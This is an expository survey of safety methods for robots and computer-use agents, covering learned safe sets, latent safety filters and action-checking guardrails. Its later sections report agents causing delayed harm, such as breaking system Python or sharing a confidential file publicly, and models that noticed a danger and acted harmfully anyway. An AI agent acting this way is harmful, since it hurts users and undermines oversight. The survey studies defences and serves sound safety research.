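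Suppose the agent has a ten-step plan that breaks no rule and ends in the safe set, and it takes the first action. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the agent, it reaches the state the plan predicted, and the nine remaining actions still lead through harmless states to the same last state. Because that state is in the safe set, some permitted action leads from it to another state in the set. Adding that action gives a new ten-step plan that also breaks no rule and ends in the set. The agent may find a better plan, but it can always use this one, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

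The argument doesn't depend on the number ten. A longer plan helps the agent do its task well and lets it start from more places, but it isn't needed for safety.

The proof requires an acceptable plan at the start, an exact model, no disturbances, and rules and obstacles that don't change between steps. Small departures from these assumptions matter most at the edge of the set. If the car is 18.75 m from the obstacle and brakes at 5.5 m/s² instead of 6, it hits the obstacle at 4.3 m/s.

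### Why exact sets are out of reach

The car's safe set has a simple formula because the car has only a position and a speed. An arm with six joints has a position and a speed for each joint, which makes 12 state variables. Its motors also have limited torque, and the torque each joint needs depends on how the others are moving. The standard numerical method for finding a safe set divides the states into a grid and works backwards from the harmful ones. Derajić puts the method's practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, six variables need 16 billion points and twelve need about 2 × 10²⁰.

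A standstill is a simple choice of safe state. If a robot can hold still without touching anything, it can do so for ever, so the planner can require every plan to end at zero speed. But a car that plans one second ahead could then never drive faster than 6 m/s, even on an empty road, because that is the most speed it can lose in a second.

In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a simulated robot arm lost when its plans had to end in a safe state. The arm had to reach a target near obstacles. The planner that ended every plan at a standstill never failed, but its combined penalty for distance from the target and control effort was always more than 30% above the lowest achievable. With plans of the same length and a learned safe set, the penalty was about 15–18% above the lowest achievable.

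A neural network learns to predict the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within 45 steps without breaking a limit, given its position and direction of motion. The training examples use random positions and directions. Generating 600,000 examples for four moving joints took about ten hours, and generating 1.2 million for five joints took about 72 hours. A state counts as safe if its speed is below the network's prediction minus a safety margin.

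The margin makes the set smaller, but a smaller set isn't necessarily control-invariant. Suppose a learned set for the car leaves out all speeds between 5 and 6 m/s by mistake. The car can stop from every state that remains, but braking from 6.3 m/s takes it to 5.7 m/s after one step, which is outside the set. A planner that must end in the set may then find no acceptable plan, even though the car is in no danger. Engineers often soften the requirement by letting plans end outside the set at a heavy penalty. The planner then always has a plan, but following it may lead to a real violation.

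### Moving the requirement along the plan

Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, observe that one safe state anywhere in the plan is enough for now, because the agent knows how to reach it. Ideally, the planner would require at least one state in the plan to be in the safe set, but numerical solvers handle "or" conditions badly. The receding constraint instead requires one particular state to be in the set, and which state that is changes as time passes.

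The car with the gap in its set has to brake fully, and its ten-step plan ends at 6.3 m/s, inside the set. One step later, that state is the ninth in the plan. The planner now strictly requires the ninth state to be in the set, which is possible because the previous plan reached it, and only encourages the tenth to be. The tenth is at 5.7 m/s, in the gap. After another step, the requirement is on the eighth state, and the tenth is at 5.1 m/s, still in the gap. At the next step, the tenth is at 4.5 m/s, back in the set, so the planner can move the requirement back to the end of the plan and repeat the process.

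If the plan's end stays outside the set for too long, the required state gets closer until the robot reaches it. The robot then gives up its task and follows a path from that state to a standstill. This safe stop needs a cautious set, in which every state allows the robot to stop, and a computer that finds the path in time. The set doesn't have to be control-invariant. The proof also assumes an exact model.

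The 2023 paper contains a mistake in its proof of recursive feasibility, which the 2026 paper corrects. The original condition required that the robot be able to return to the set from every state in it within the length of the plan. The corrected condition requires one fixed number of steps that works for every state. The car's set with the gap meets the original condition because the car can always return within three steps. It fails the corrected condition for ten-step plans because, for each number of steps from one to ten, there is a speed from which full braking for that many steps leaves the car in the gap. The difference matters because the robot replans, and each new plan may satisfy the requirement with a different state. That state may need a different number of steps to return, so the end of the plan could miss the set every time.

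The 2023 tests used a simulated arm with three joints and a target close to the limit of one joint. Each plan covered 0.175 seconds in 35 steps of 5 milliseconds. Each planner made 100 attempts from the same starting positions. Attempts that neither reached the target nor broke a limit ended in a safe stop.

| Planner | Reached the target | Broke a limit (2% margin) | Broke a limit (10% margin) |
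|---|---|---|---|
| No end requirement | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Softened end requirement | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| Softened end requirement and safe stop | 70 | 19 | 8 |
| Strict end requirement and safe stop | 70 | 22 | 9 |
| Receding constraint and safe stop | 77 | 5 | 3 |

The softened requirement made no difference by itself. The safe stop prevented many of the failures, and the receding constraint prevented more and let the arm complete more tasks. But the receding planner would not have achieved these results in real time, because it had a single 5-millisecond step to compute its stopping path and the computation took up to 80 milliseconds.

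### From simulation to a real arm

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* removes most of that delay. The solver runs one iteration per step instead of running until it converges, and the 45-step limit on stopping keeps the problem small. Computing the stopping path then took 1.7 milliseconds on average and less than 5 milliseconds in 99.76% of cases.

The paper also tests a parallel version, which solves one planning problem for every step of the plan. Each problem requires a different state to be in the set, and the method uses the solution whose safe state is furthest ahead. This version works under a weaker condition on the set than the receding constraint does, but it needs as many processors as the plan has steps. The experiments solved the problems one after another, so they did not measure the parallel version's real computing time.

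The main test simulates the Unitree Z1, a commercial arm, with four of its six joints moving. Each planner made 400 attempts to reach a target close to a ball and the floor. With 15-step plans (75 milliseconds) and no end requirement, almost 70% of attempts ended in a collision or a violated joint limit. With plans of up to 30 steps, the planners with a safe stop failed less often than the one with a softened end requirement. With 45-step plans and a safety margin above 30%, the receding planner failed in fewer than 2% of attempts. It completed 99% of its planning steps in less than 4.8 milliseconds each. The equivalent time was 4.7 milliseconds for the planner without an end requirement and 7.8 for the softened version, which was too slow for the 5-millisecond step.

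These failures are possible because the learned sets don't meet the conditions of the proofs. Lunardi and colleagues checked 100,000 states near the edge of each set, where errors are most likely:

| Condition | States that fail it, four joints | States that fail it, five joints |
|---|---|---|
| Control-invariant set | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Condition for the receding constraint | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Condition for the parallel version | 0.02% | 0.07% |

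They think this is why the new planners do better in practice. The explanation fits the parallel version, but the receding planner's condition still fails at about three quarters as many states as ordinary control invariance does. Much of that planner's advantage may come from the safe stop and from extra checks on each plan, which the simpler planners in the comparison lacked. The 2023 results suggest that both the safe stop and the moving requirement help.

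Another test introduced errors into the model by randomly changing the weight and balance of the arm's parts in simulation. Larger errors caused more failures. Excluding the planner that always ends at a standstill, the receding and parallel planners performed best. With small safety margins around joints and obstacles, they had about 10% fewer failures than the planners with an end requirement or with none. The theory does not account for such errors, and the researchers set the margins by hand.

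They also ran the receding planner on a real Z1 with all six joints moving. A person holding a box led the arm towards obstacles, and the arm followed the box without breaking any limits. Because friction in the joints interfered with feedback, the planner started each new plan from its own previous prediction instead of the arm's measured position, and the arm's built-in controller then followed the plan. The test therefore shows that the method can run on a real arm, but it gives little evidence of how well replanning corrects a wrong model. Only 92% of the cycles finished within the 10-millisecond step, though the researchers expect faster software to raise that share.

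### A learned model with a proven fallback

Lunardi and colleagues learn the safe set and trust the model. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) instead start with a small safe set and a backup controller known to keep the real system inside it. Their agent, SafeMPC, learns the model while it operates.

SafeMPC begins with a rough physical model and learns the model's error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess and a standard deviation. For each action, it computes an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains the true next state with high probability. It then computes another ellipsoid that covers where the next action could lead from anywhere in the previous one, and repeats this until the end of the plan. A plan is acceptable only if every ellipsoid stays within the limits and the last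 one lies entirely inside the safe set.

Koller and colleagues could not prove recursive feasibility, meaning that a new acceptable plan exists at every step, so the agent keeps the last acceptable plan it found. If the next search fails, it carries out the next action of that plan. If the plan runs out, the backup controller takes over. With this fallback, an agent that starts in the safe set has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never breaking a limit during the whole operation, where the designer chooses δ. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each step separately.

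The proof assumes that the model's error is smooth and that its complexity has a known bound. The theoretical ellipsoids can be much larger than necessary, so the experiments used a fixed width of two standard deviations, which the proof doesn't strictly cover.

In one experiment, the agent explored the behaviour of a simulated pendulum that it had to keep from falling over. It could try an action only if it had a plan for returning to the safe set. With one-step plans it had to stay close to the set and soon stopped learning much. Four-step plans gave it the most information. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the set, and the agent became too cautious.

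A short plan for returning to safety is a poor guide to doing the task well. A racing driver needs to look much further ahead to judge a corner than to plan an emergency stop. In an extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), the agent makes two plans that share their first action. The performance plan estimates how well the task will go, and the safety plan shows that the agent can still get back to the safe set after that action.

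The test used a simulated cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target just short of the end of a rail. Each setting had six repetitions of eight runs. The comparison planner had no safety plan and kept to the limits only approximately. The task cost is the average for successful runs at the end of training, and lower is better.

| Steps in the performance plan | Failed runs, no safety plan | Failed runs, two-step safety plan | Task cost, no safety plan | Task cost, two-step safety plan |
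|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

Longer performance plans reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them, and 15-step plans did worse than 10-step plans. Koller and colleagues suggest that the 15-step planner often couldn't find an acceptable plan and had no backup. Adding a two-step safety plan prevented every failure, and with 15-step performance plans it raised the task cost by 7%. With 5-step performance plans, the agent was safe but hardly did the task.

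With no failures in 48 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers also designed the agent's backup controller from the true equations of the cart and pole, and such equations might not be available for other systems.

### When the safe set depends on what the robot sees

An arm in a fixed workspace can use one safe set for every task. A mobile robot discovers obstacles as it moves, so it needs a different set for each new view of its surroundings. Derajić computes the sets for many example scenes in advance and trains a network to produce one for a new scene within milliseconds. In simulations and on real robots, planners that used these sets avoided collisions better than planners that used only the distance to obstacles, especially with short horizons. But learning the set removes two conditions that the recursive feasibility proof depends on.

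One concern is the accuracy of the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 m to stop, but the obstacle is 17 m away. If the network estimates the stopping distance as 16 m, the planner accepts the state as safe. The same error would do no harm if the obstacle were 40 m away, so average error is again a poor guide to safety. Testing sampled states also doesn't guarantee that the network is accurate for the states in between.

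In most of the methods, Derajić limits the effect of the network's errors by having the network learn only how much to subtract from the measured distance, and by preventing it from subtracting a negative amount. The set then can't include a position inside a detected obstacle, however large the error. It can still include irrecoverable states in front of the obstacle, as in the example. The safe stop for robot arms similarly fails if the learned set contains a state from which the arm can't stop.

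The proof also needs the set to stay the same from one step to the next. Suppose the car's plan ends inside the set, at 15 m/s and 20 m before a wall. Then the sensors detect a parked van 10 m in front of the wall. The old plan now ends 10 m from the van, outside the new set, and adding one more action can't repair it. Whether the car still has an acceptable plan depends on how early the sensors detected the van.

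Derajić therefore assumes that the robot detects every obstacle in time to avoid it, which limits how fast the robot may drive for a given sensor range. This isn't always enough, because the only manoeuvre that avoids the new obstacle may lead into one the robot already knew about. The robot has to check after every observation that it is still inside the updated set, or keep an extra margin in case it isn't.

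## A safety filter computed inside a world model

Engineers can derive a robot arm's safe set from equations for its joint limits and its distance to an obstacle, but nobody has a practical equation for whether a robot is about to spill an open bag of sweets. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore have the robot learn such hazards from camera images. They train a world model on recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour, and a classifier to recognise failures from the model's latent state. Another network then learns from imagined experience whether the robot can still avoid failure.

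The result is a latent safety filter, which checks each action that a person or another program proposes and replaces it if it would lead to an irrecoverable state. In theory the check covers all future time, although the filter imagines only one step when it runs. In practice, the discount factor, the training data and the world model limit how far ahead it can detect harm.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

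The filter is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the largest set of states from which a system can stay safe forever. The method starts from a margin l(z), a number that is positive if state z is safe and negative if it is a failure. The margin could be the distance to the obstacle in the braking car example, and it is the classifier's output in the bag of sweets example.

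The value V(z) is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as well as possible from z onwards. For the car at 15 m/s, V(z) is the worst safety reading described earlier with its sign reversed. It is +1.25 when the obstacle is 20 m away and −1.75 when the obstacle is 17 m away. A negative value means failure is certain or has already happened.

The value follows a simple rule, where z′ is the next state:

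V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

In continuous time, the corresponding rule is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name. The rule has a drawback for learning, because wrong values can satisfy it too. Suppose a robot can stay in a safe state with a margin of 1. The rule then requires V = min{1, V}, which is true for the correct value of 1 but also for −5. Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version:

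V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

With γ = 0.9, the equation for the same state becomes V = 0.1 + 0.9 × min{1, V}, whose only solution is V = 1. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting guarantees that repeated updates converge to a single solution.

### Danger passing back along a chain

Suppose the bag has five states. From "upright", the robot can hold the bag still or tilt it. From "tilted", it can straighten the bag or tilt it further, which makes the sweets slide. Once they are sliding, every action leads to "at the edge" and then to "spilled", which is permanent. The margin is −1 for "spilled" and +1 for the other states. The calculation starts with each state's value equal to its margin and updates all five values at once, with γ = 0.9.

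| State | Value at the start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sliding | 1 | 1 | −0.62 |
| At the edge | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Spilled | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first update, the value of "at the edge" becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. In the second, the value of "sliding" becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.62. Further updates change nothing. The negative values spread back one state per update but never reach "tilted", because the robot can still straighten the bag there. The classifier rates "sliding" as safe because nothing has spilled yet, but the negative value shows that a spill is certain.

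The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, such as 0.1, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it uses the action with the highest value instead. For example, the filter lets a person tilt an upright bag, but if the person tries to tilt it further, the predicted value is −0.62, so the filter straightens the bag.

Such a switch can be abrupt. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes smoother filters that change the proposed action as little as possible. A setting controls how strongly they intervene as the robot nears the boundary.

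### The worst moment instead of a total

A cost critic adds up future harm, while the value function keeps only the lowest safety margin. If each step of contact has a cost of 1, a brief touch totals 1 and a contact lasting 50 steps totals 50, ignoring the discount. A limit of 2 on total cost allows the touch. The value is negative in both cases, however many safe steps follow, so a filter that allows only positive values forbids both. But the value is less useful once failure is certain, because a brief touch and a long contact get the same value if their lowest margins are equal.

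Unlike a typical cost critic, the value also assumes the best possible behaviour from now on, so an unsafe task policy doesn't make a recoverable state seem irrecoverable. The filter still has to learn a good safety policy. If it never finds the action that would prevent a failure, it will treat the state as irrecoverable.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car, where they could check its output. Its F1 score was 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers or false alarms. A version with access to the car's true state scored 0.987. In tests from 250 starting states, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 and the other version in 246.

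In a simulated block-handling task, the filter cut the rate of safety violations from 36% to 20%. On a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles, it cut the spill rate from 73.4% to 26.4%. The filter helps with a hazard that nobody wrote down as an equation, but it doesn't eliminate it.

Later versions reduce the need to train a new filter for each hazard or robot. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user give the filter, while the robot is running, an image of what to avoid. *CrossSafe* (2026) trains a single filter on four two-armed robots and five tasks, and the filter also reduced collisions on a fifth robot not in the training data.

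### Does the value really cover all future time?

Discounting brings back a time limit. If every safe-looking state has a margin of +1 and failure has a margin of −1, the value of a state from which failure is certain in k steps is

V = 1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.9, as in the chain, the value becomes positive at seven steps. A filter with a threshold of zero would allow an action that made a spill certain seven steps later, and would signal danger only after the spill had become unavoidable.

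Nakamura and colleagues use γ = 0.9999, which moves this point to about 6,900 steps, or nearly eight minutes at their control rate of 15 steps per second. But the figure depends on the size of the classifier's output for a failure. If the output for a spill is −0.1 instead of −1, the value becomes positive at about 950 steps, or just over a minute.

The filter must also learn these values from short rollouts, which lasted 25 imagined steps in the car test. The values can still reflect danger more than 25 steps ahead, because later updates use the values that earlier ones produced, as in the chain. But a one-step update carries information about danger back by only one step at a time, and it can carry back errors in the estimates too.

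In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much warning this loses. They trained networks to predict whether a humanoid robot following a fixed policy would lose its balance or be hit by a ball. Their method updates the network using the worst safety reading over a random number of recorded steps, sometimes including the network's estimate for the state at the end of those steps, instead of always updating from the next state. Each episode began with a disturbance that pushed the robot towards danger. The table shows how much of the time between the start of the episode and the failure remained when the network first predicted the failure.

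| Average steps per update | Flat ground | Rough ground | Avoiding balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discounted update) | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| 2 | 57% | 52% | 45% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 96% | 99% |
| 100 | 99.98% | 98% | 99% |

A network that always predicted danger would also score 100%, but these networks estimated the margin accurately too. On flat ground, the mean squared error was 0.09 with 100-step updates and 1.04 with the discounted one-step update. All the networks trained for 2,000 steps, so the one-step method might have caught up with more training. Its discount factor also rose only to 0.99, much lower than Nakamura and colleagues use.

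When balls were thrown at a real humanoid, 100-step updates gave 74% of the possible warning time and the discounted one-step update gave 14%, a similar gap. When people pushed the robot off balance, two-step updates did best, with 84%. Chen and colleagues suggest that long updates depend on the future being predictable, which it isn't with noisy body sensors.

Longer updates can't reveal harm that occurs after the recording ends. Chen and colleagues assume that a robot stays safe if it finishes an episode safely, but they acknowledge that this may be false. The assumption is reasonable when a robot has regained its balance, but not when a pan is still heating up.

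### When the world model is wrong

A value computed in imagination can be wrong for the real world even if it is correct for the model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a car that never entered one of the two areas it had to avoid. When they simulated driving into that area with the model, the simulated car jumped to a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts would learn to treat the area as safe.

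UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and the filter gives a state a negative margin if the networks disagree too much about the step that led to it. They set the limit on disagreement using recordings kept out of training. Because the limit is part of the margin, the value function also learns to rate as unsafe the states from which the robot can't get back to familiar ones.

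They tested it with a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of three while keeping the top one on the stack. Each filter made 1,000 attempts:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| UNISafe trained only on successful attempts | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |

UNISafe intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the original filter. It needed examples of failure as well as the limit on disagreement, since training only on successes left the failure rate at 28%. Seo and colleagues also tested both filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, replaying 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower, and UNISafe let fewer towers collapse.

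UNISafe has the same weakness as rollouts that stop when an ensemble disagrees, because the networks can agree on a false prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error directly. After each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest value. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, but a state within the radius has a value of 0.1. If the threshold is 0.15, the filter intervenes. In the slippery zone, the measured error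 rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also ran 480 tests on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The tests replayed recorded actions under four filters. With normal recordings, every filter prevented a significant number of failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, while the original filter and ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold during operation, mostly did not. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competitor.

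UNISafe still had the lowest failure rate in a simulated shelf task with deliberate mismatches between model and reality. But it often stalled before finishing, and the new filter completed more attempts.

The new filter can react to an error only after observing it, which helps if the error appears while the robot can still avoid failure. An error that builds up slowly may be too small to notice at any single step. If a model underestimates the heating of a pan by 0.01°C per step, then at 15 steps per second its forecast for one minute ahead is 9°C too low. Cao and Bansal's guarantee limits how often the one-step error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails.

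### Hazards the latent state doesn't contain

In Kwon and colleagues' driving model, an obstacle faded from the latent state during a rollout. A hazard can also be missing from the start, because the sensors don't capture it or because the model discards it when compressing the image.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a slow hazard of this kind. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

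The camera-only filter often intervened early enough, but its safety policy left the pan on the hotplate. In one example, its world model predicted overheating even when the robot lifted the pan. If the model predicts failure for both lifting and waiting, the value function does not favor lifting.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The robot still used only the ordinary camera when it ran, and it now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The new model had learned how lifting affects the temperature. The filter still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with both cameras.

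Another test involved an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% before more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues then took a simpler filter, which checks 16 imagined steps and has no learned value function, and lowered its limit on predicted risk until only about 12% of spills should get through. With a full bottle, the robot spilled rice in 14% of trials, with or without an added touch sensor. With an empty bottle, the filter let it pour in 60% of trials with the touch sensor but only 18% without it. Stricter limits can compensate for missing information, but the filter then blocks many harmless actions.

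When certain information is missing from the model's latent state, no limit is strict enough to help. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a system that has one visible and one hidden quantity. The hidden quantity grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero, and the system becomes less safe as it grows. The visible quantity stays constant, and the model predicts it perfectly. A safe run and an unsafe one produce identical latent states and actions, so no program that uses only those can distinguish them.

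The filter can guarantee safety if the hidden quantity stays within known bounds. Suppose a driving model leaves out brake temperature, but the brakes cool fast enough that they never exceed 400°C. The filter can then always keep a margin equal to the stopping distance at 400°C. The paper shows that the total margin must cover both the model's prediction error and the largest difference in safety between states that look the same to the filter.

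Adding a sensor doesn't help if the world model discards the information it provides. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball. The camera images showed the block, but the world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which left the block out. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, a filter using this latent state never both allowed the safe action and refused the dangerous one.

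The researchers compared the filter inside the world model with a filter that had its own image encoder, trained only to predict contact. Both filters checked one action at a time, with braking as the fallback, and each had a threshold meant to let through 2% of dangerous actions.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Hit a wall or the block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 48% |
| Uses the planner's latent state | 39% | 4% |
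| Uses its own encoder | 72% | 7% |

The filter with its own encoder prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training instead made little difference, and the ball reached only 32% of goals. The labels covered only contacts during the braking that followed an action, so they wouldn't train an encoder to keep information about later harm. The goal figures include only episodes in which the block didn't cut off the goal.

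## Computer-use agents whose mistakes surface later

A computer-use agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that operates software for a person by clicking, typing and running commands. Its mistakes can take weeks to cause harm, and the delay isn't determined by physics. For example, a project may need a newer version of the programming language Python, so the agent upgrades the operating system's copy and the project works. But other services on the machine depend on the old version and may fail at the next restart, long after the agent has reported success. The repair may require reinstalling the system. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) observed an upgrade of this kind and describe it in *SafePred*.

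*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each step looks routine on its own, but the danger builds up before the harmful action. An agent finds a confidential file and moves it to a shared folder. Later it creates a public link to the folder, which lets anyone read the file.

The agent has to predict what the upgrade will break before starting it, but it can prevent the leak just by remembering what the folder contains and refusing to create the link. Researchers have tried both prediction and memory in guardrails, which are programs that check each action before the agent carries it out.

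### A forecast in words

SafePred uses a language model as its world model. The model receives a text description of the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, a list of safety rules and up to seven recent steps. It writes a short-term forecast of the next screen, such as a dialog box that will open, and a long-term forecast of whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or does something the agent can't undo. The long-term forecast doesn't list the steps in between. The model then checks both forecasts against the safety rules. If the risk is too high, it outputs the reason, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action.

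In one test, the agent was about to write a placeholder password into a command. SafePred predicted that the password could later leak through logs or shared code. The agent stopped and waited for the user to type the password instead.

Chen, Liao and colleagues give two reasons for not predicting one screen after another. Language models that serve as world models usually learn to predict only the next state, so errors compound along a chain of predictions. New dangers, such as a malicious message, can also appear at any stage, and a rollout of limited length can't cover them in advance. The second reason is weaker, because a verbal forecast can't foresee a message that hasn't arrived either. A verbal forecast also has no intermediate states for engineers to compare with what happened.

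### Three tasks to improve

Chen, Liao and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark for desktop agents. They classed 44 of the tasks as long-term risks, such as sending a confidential spreadsheet, changing file permissions or writing insecure code. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the safety rules and completed the task.

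Without any guardrail, the agent followed the rules on 41 of the 44 long-term tasks (93.2%). SafePred raised this to all 44, so its entire safety improvement on long-term risks comes from three tasks.

The paper also reports that SafePred completed 35.0% of the long-term tasks, and 34.0% while following the rules. Both figures are identical to those for the whole benchmark, and 35.0% of 44 would be 15.4 tasks, so they are almost certainly a copying error. Subtracting the short-term results from the totals gives 11 completed long-term tasks (25%), compared with 10 without a guardrail. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages:

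| | No guardrail | General safety prompt | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk (44 tasks): followed the rules | 41 | 44 | 44 |
| Long-term risk: completed the task | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Short-term risk (56 tasks): followed the rules | 46 | 51 | 55 |
| Short-term risk: completed the task | 12 | 15 | 24 |

A general instruction to behave safely also produced full compliance on the long-term tasks, but the agent then completed only one of them, whereas SafePred kept it working. When Chen, Liao and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, the results fell to 41 and 10, the same as with no guardrail. This fits their claim that the forecast helps, but the difference is only a few tasks.

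The gains on immediate risks were larger. On WASP, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions on web pages, policy compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, SafePred processed almost twice as much text as the unguarded agent and took about three times as long.

None of these tests checks whether delayed harm actually occurs. Chen, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and don't cover delayed or cumulative harm. They chose their long-term tasks by criteria such as whether an action makes later problems harder to detect, and the judge looked only at what the agent did.

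### Does the agent use the forecast?

A guardrail can improve safety even if its forecasts are poor. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SafePred-style forecasts with four language models. They supplied the forecasts either as advice or through a gate that sent risky actions back for revision.

On digital office tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, while advice alone lowered the scores of two. On simulated household tasks, the gate increased the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for only one model. The gate also used about six times as much text processing as running the agent without forecasts on the office tasks, and three times as much on the household tasks.

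Risk forecasts got worse the further ahead they reached. The safety gains could persist even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent stop and reconsider, whether or not the forecast is accurate.

Sometimes the agent can recognize a danger without forecasting. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 tasks in which the danger becomes clear only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, the agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

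DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models carried out the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to 22% or less. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80% of its harmful runs and confirmed the booking anyway. Claude and GPT models caused the harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations left much of the harmless work unfinished. A longer horizon wouldn't help with these tasks, because the agent has already seen both facts and needs to act on them.

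### JANUS

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains forecasting together with the safety judgement to make the forecasts more useful. Its example resembles the Python upgrade. An agent has set up a graphics program that needs a particular version of the graphics-card driver. Later, to train a machine-learning model, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which would break the graphics program. The guardrail has to remember the first task and predict how the new driver will affect it.

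The guardrail, Vanguard, is a fairly small language model. At each step it writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next, then uses the summary and the record so far to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only the unsafe label stops the agent. During training, half of the reward for a summary depends on how closely it matches the rest of a simulated run, and half on whether it leads to a correct judgement.

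Vanguard made its largest gain on the benchmark that Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LPS-Bench*. It has 570 cases in which agents carry out long tasks with simulated tools. Some users are malicious, while others make harmless requests where the agent may overlook a dependency between tasks or do them in a dangerous order. The table shows how often runs still ended in an unsafe result:

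| Guardrail | Unsafe runs on LPS-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Best competing guardrail | 32.3% |
| Vanguard trained without forecasts | 21.1% |
| Vanguard with the forecast removed during use | 16.3% |
| Vanguard | 7.5% |
| Vanguard with a summary of the true future | 5.3% |

Training with forecasts cut the share of unsafe runs by about two thirds, from 21.1% to 7.5%. This is much stronger evidence for forecasting than SafePred's three tasks. But a guardrail could reach 0% by stopping every run. Xiong and colleagues report completion rates for harmless tasks only on another benchmark, where Vanguard didn't lower them. They also don't separate overlooked dependencies from malicious requests, so we can't tell from the results how well Vanguard would handle the driver.

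Much of the protection came late in the run. When Vanguard had access to only the first quarter of each run, 49.8% of runs still ended unsafely. That fell to 27.9% when it had access to half and 15.1% when it had access to three quarters.

### What SafetyDrift measures

A guardrail can also account for the risk that has already built up. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules convert these into one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, reading sensitive customer records raises the level to "mild", and sending an email after that counts as a violation.

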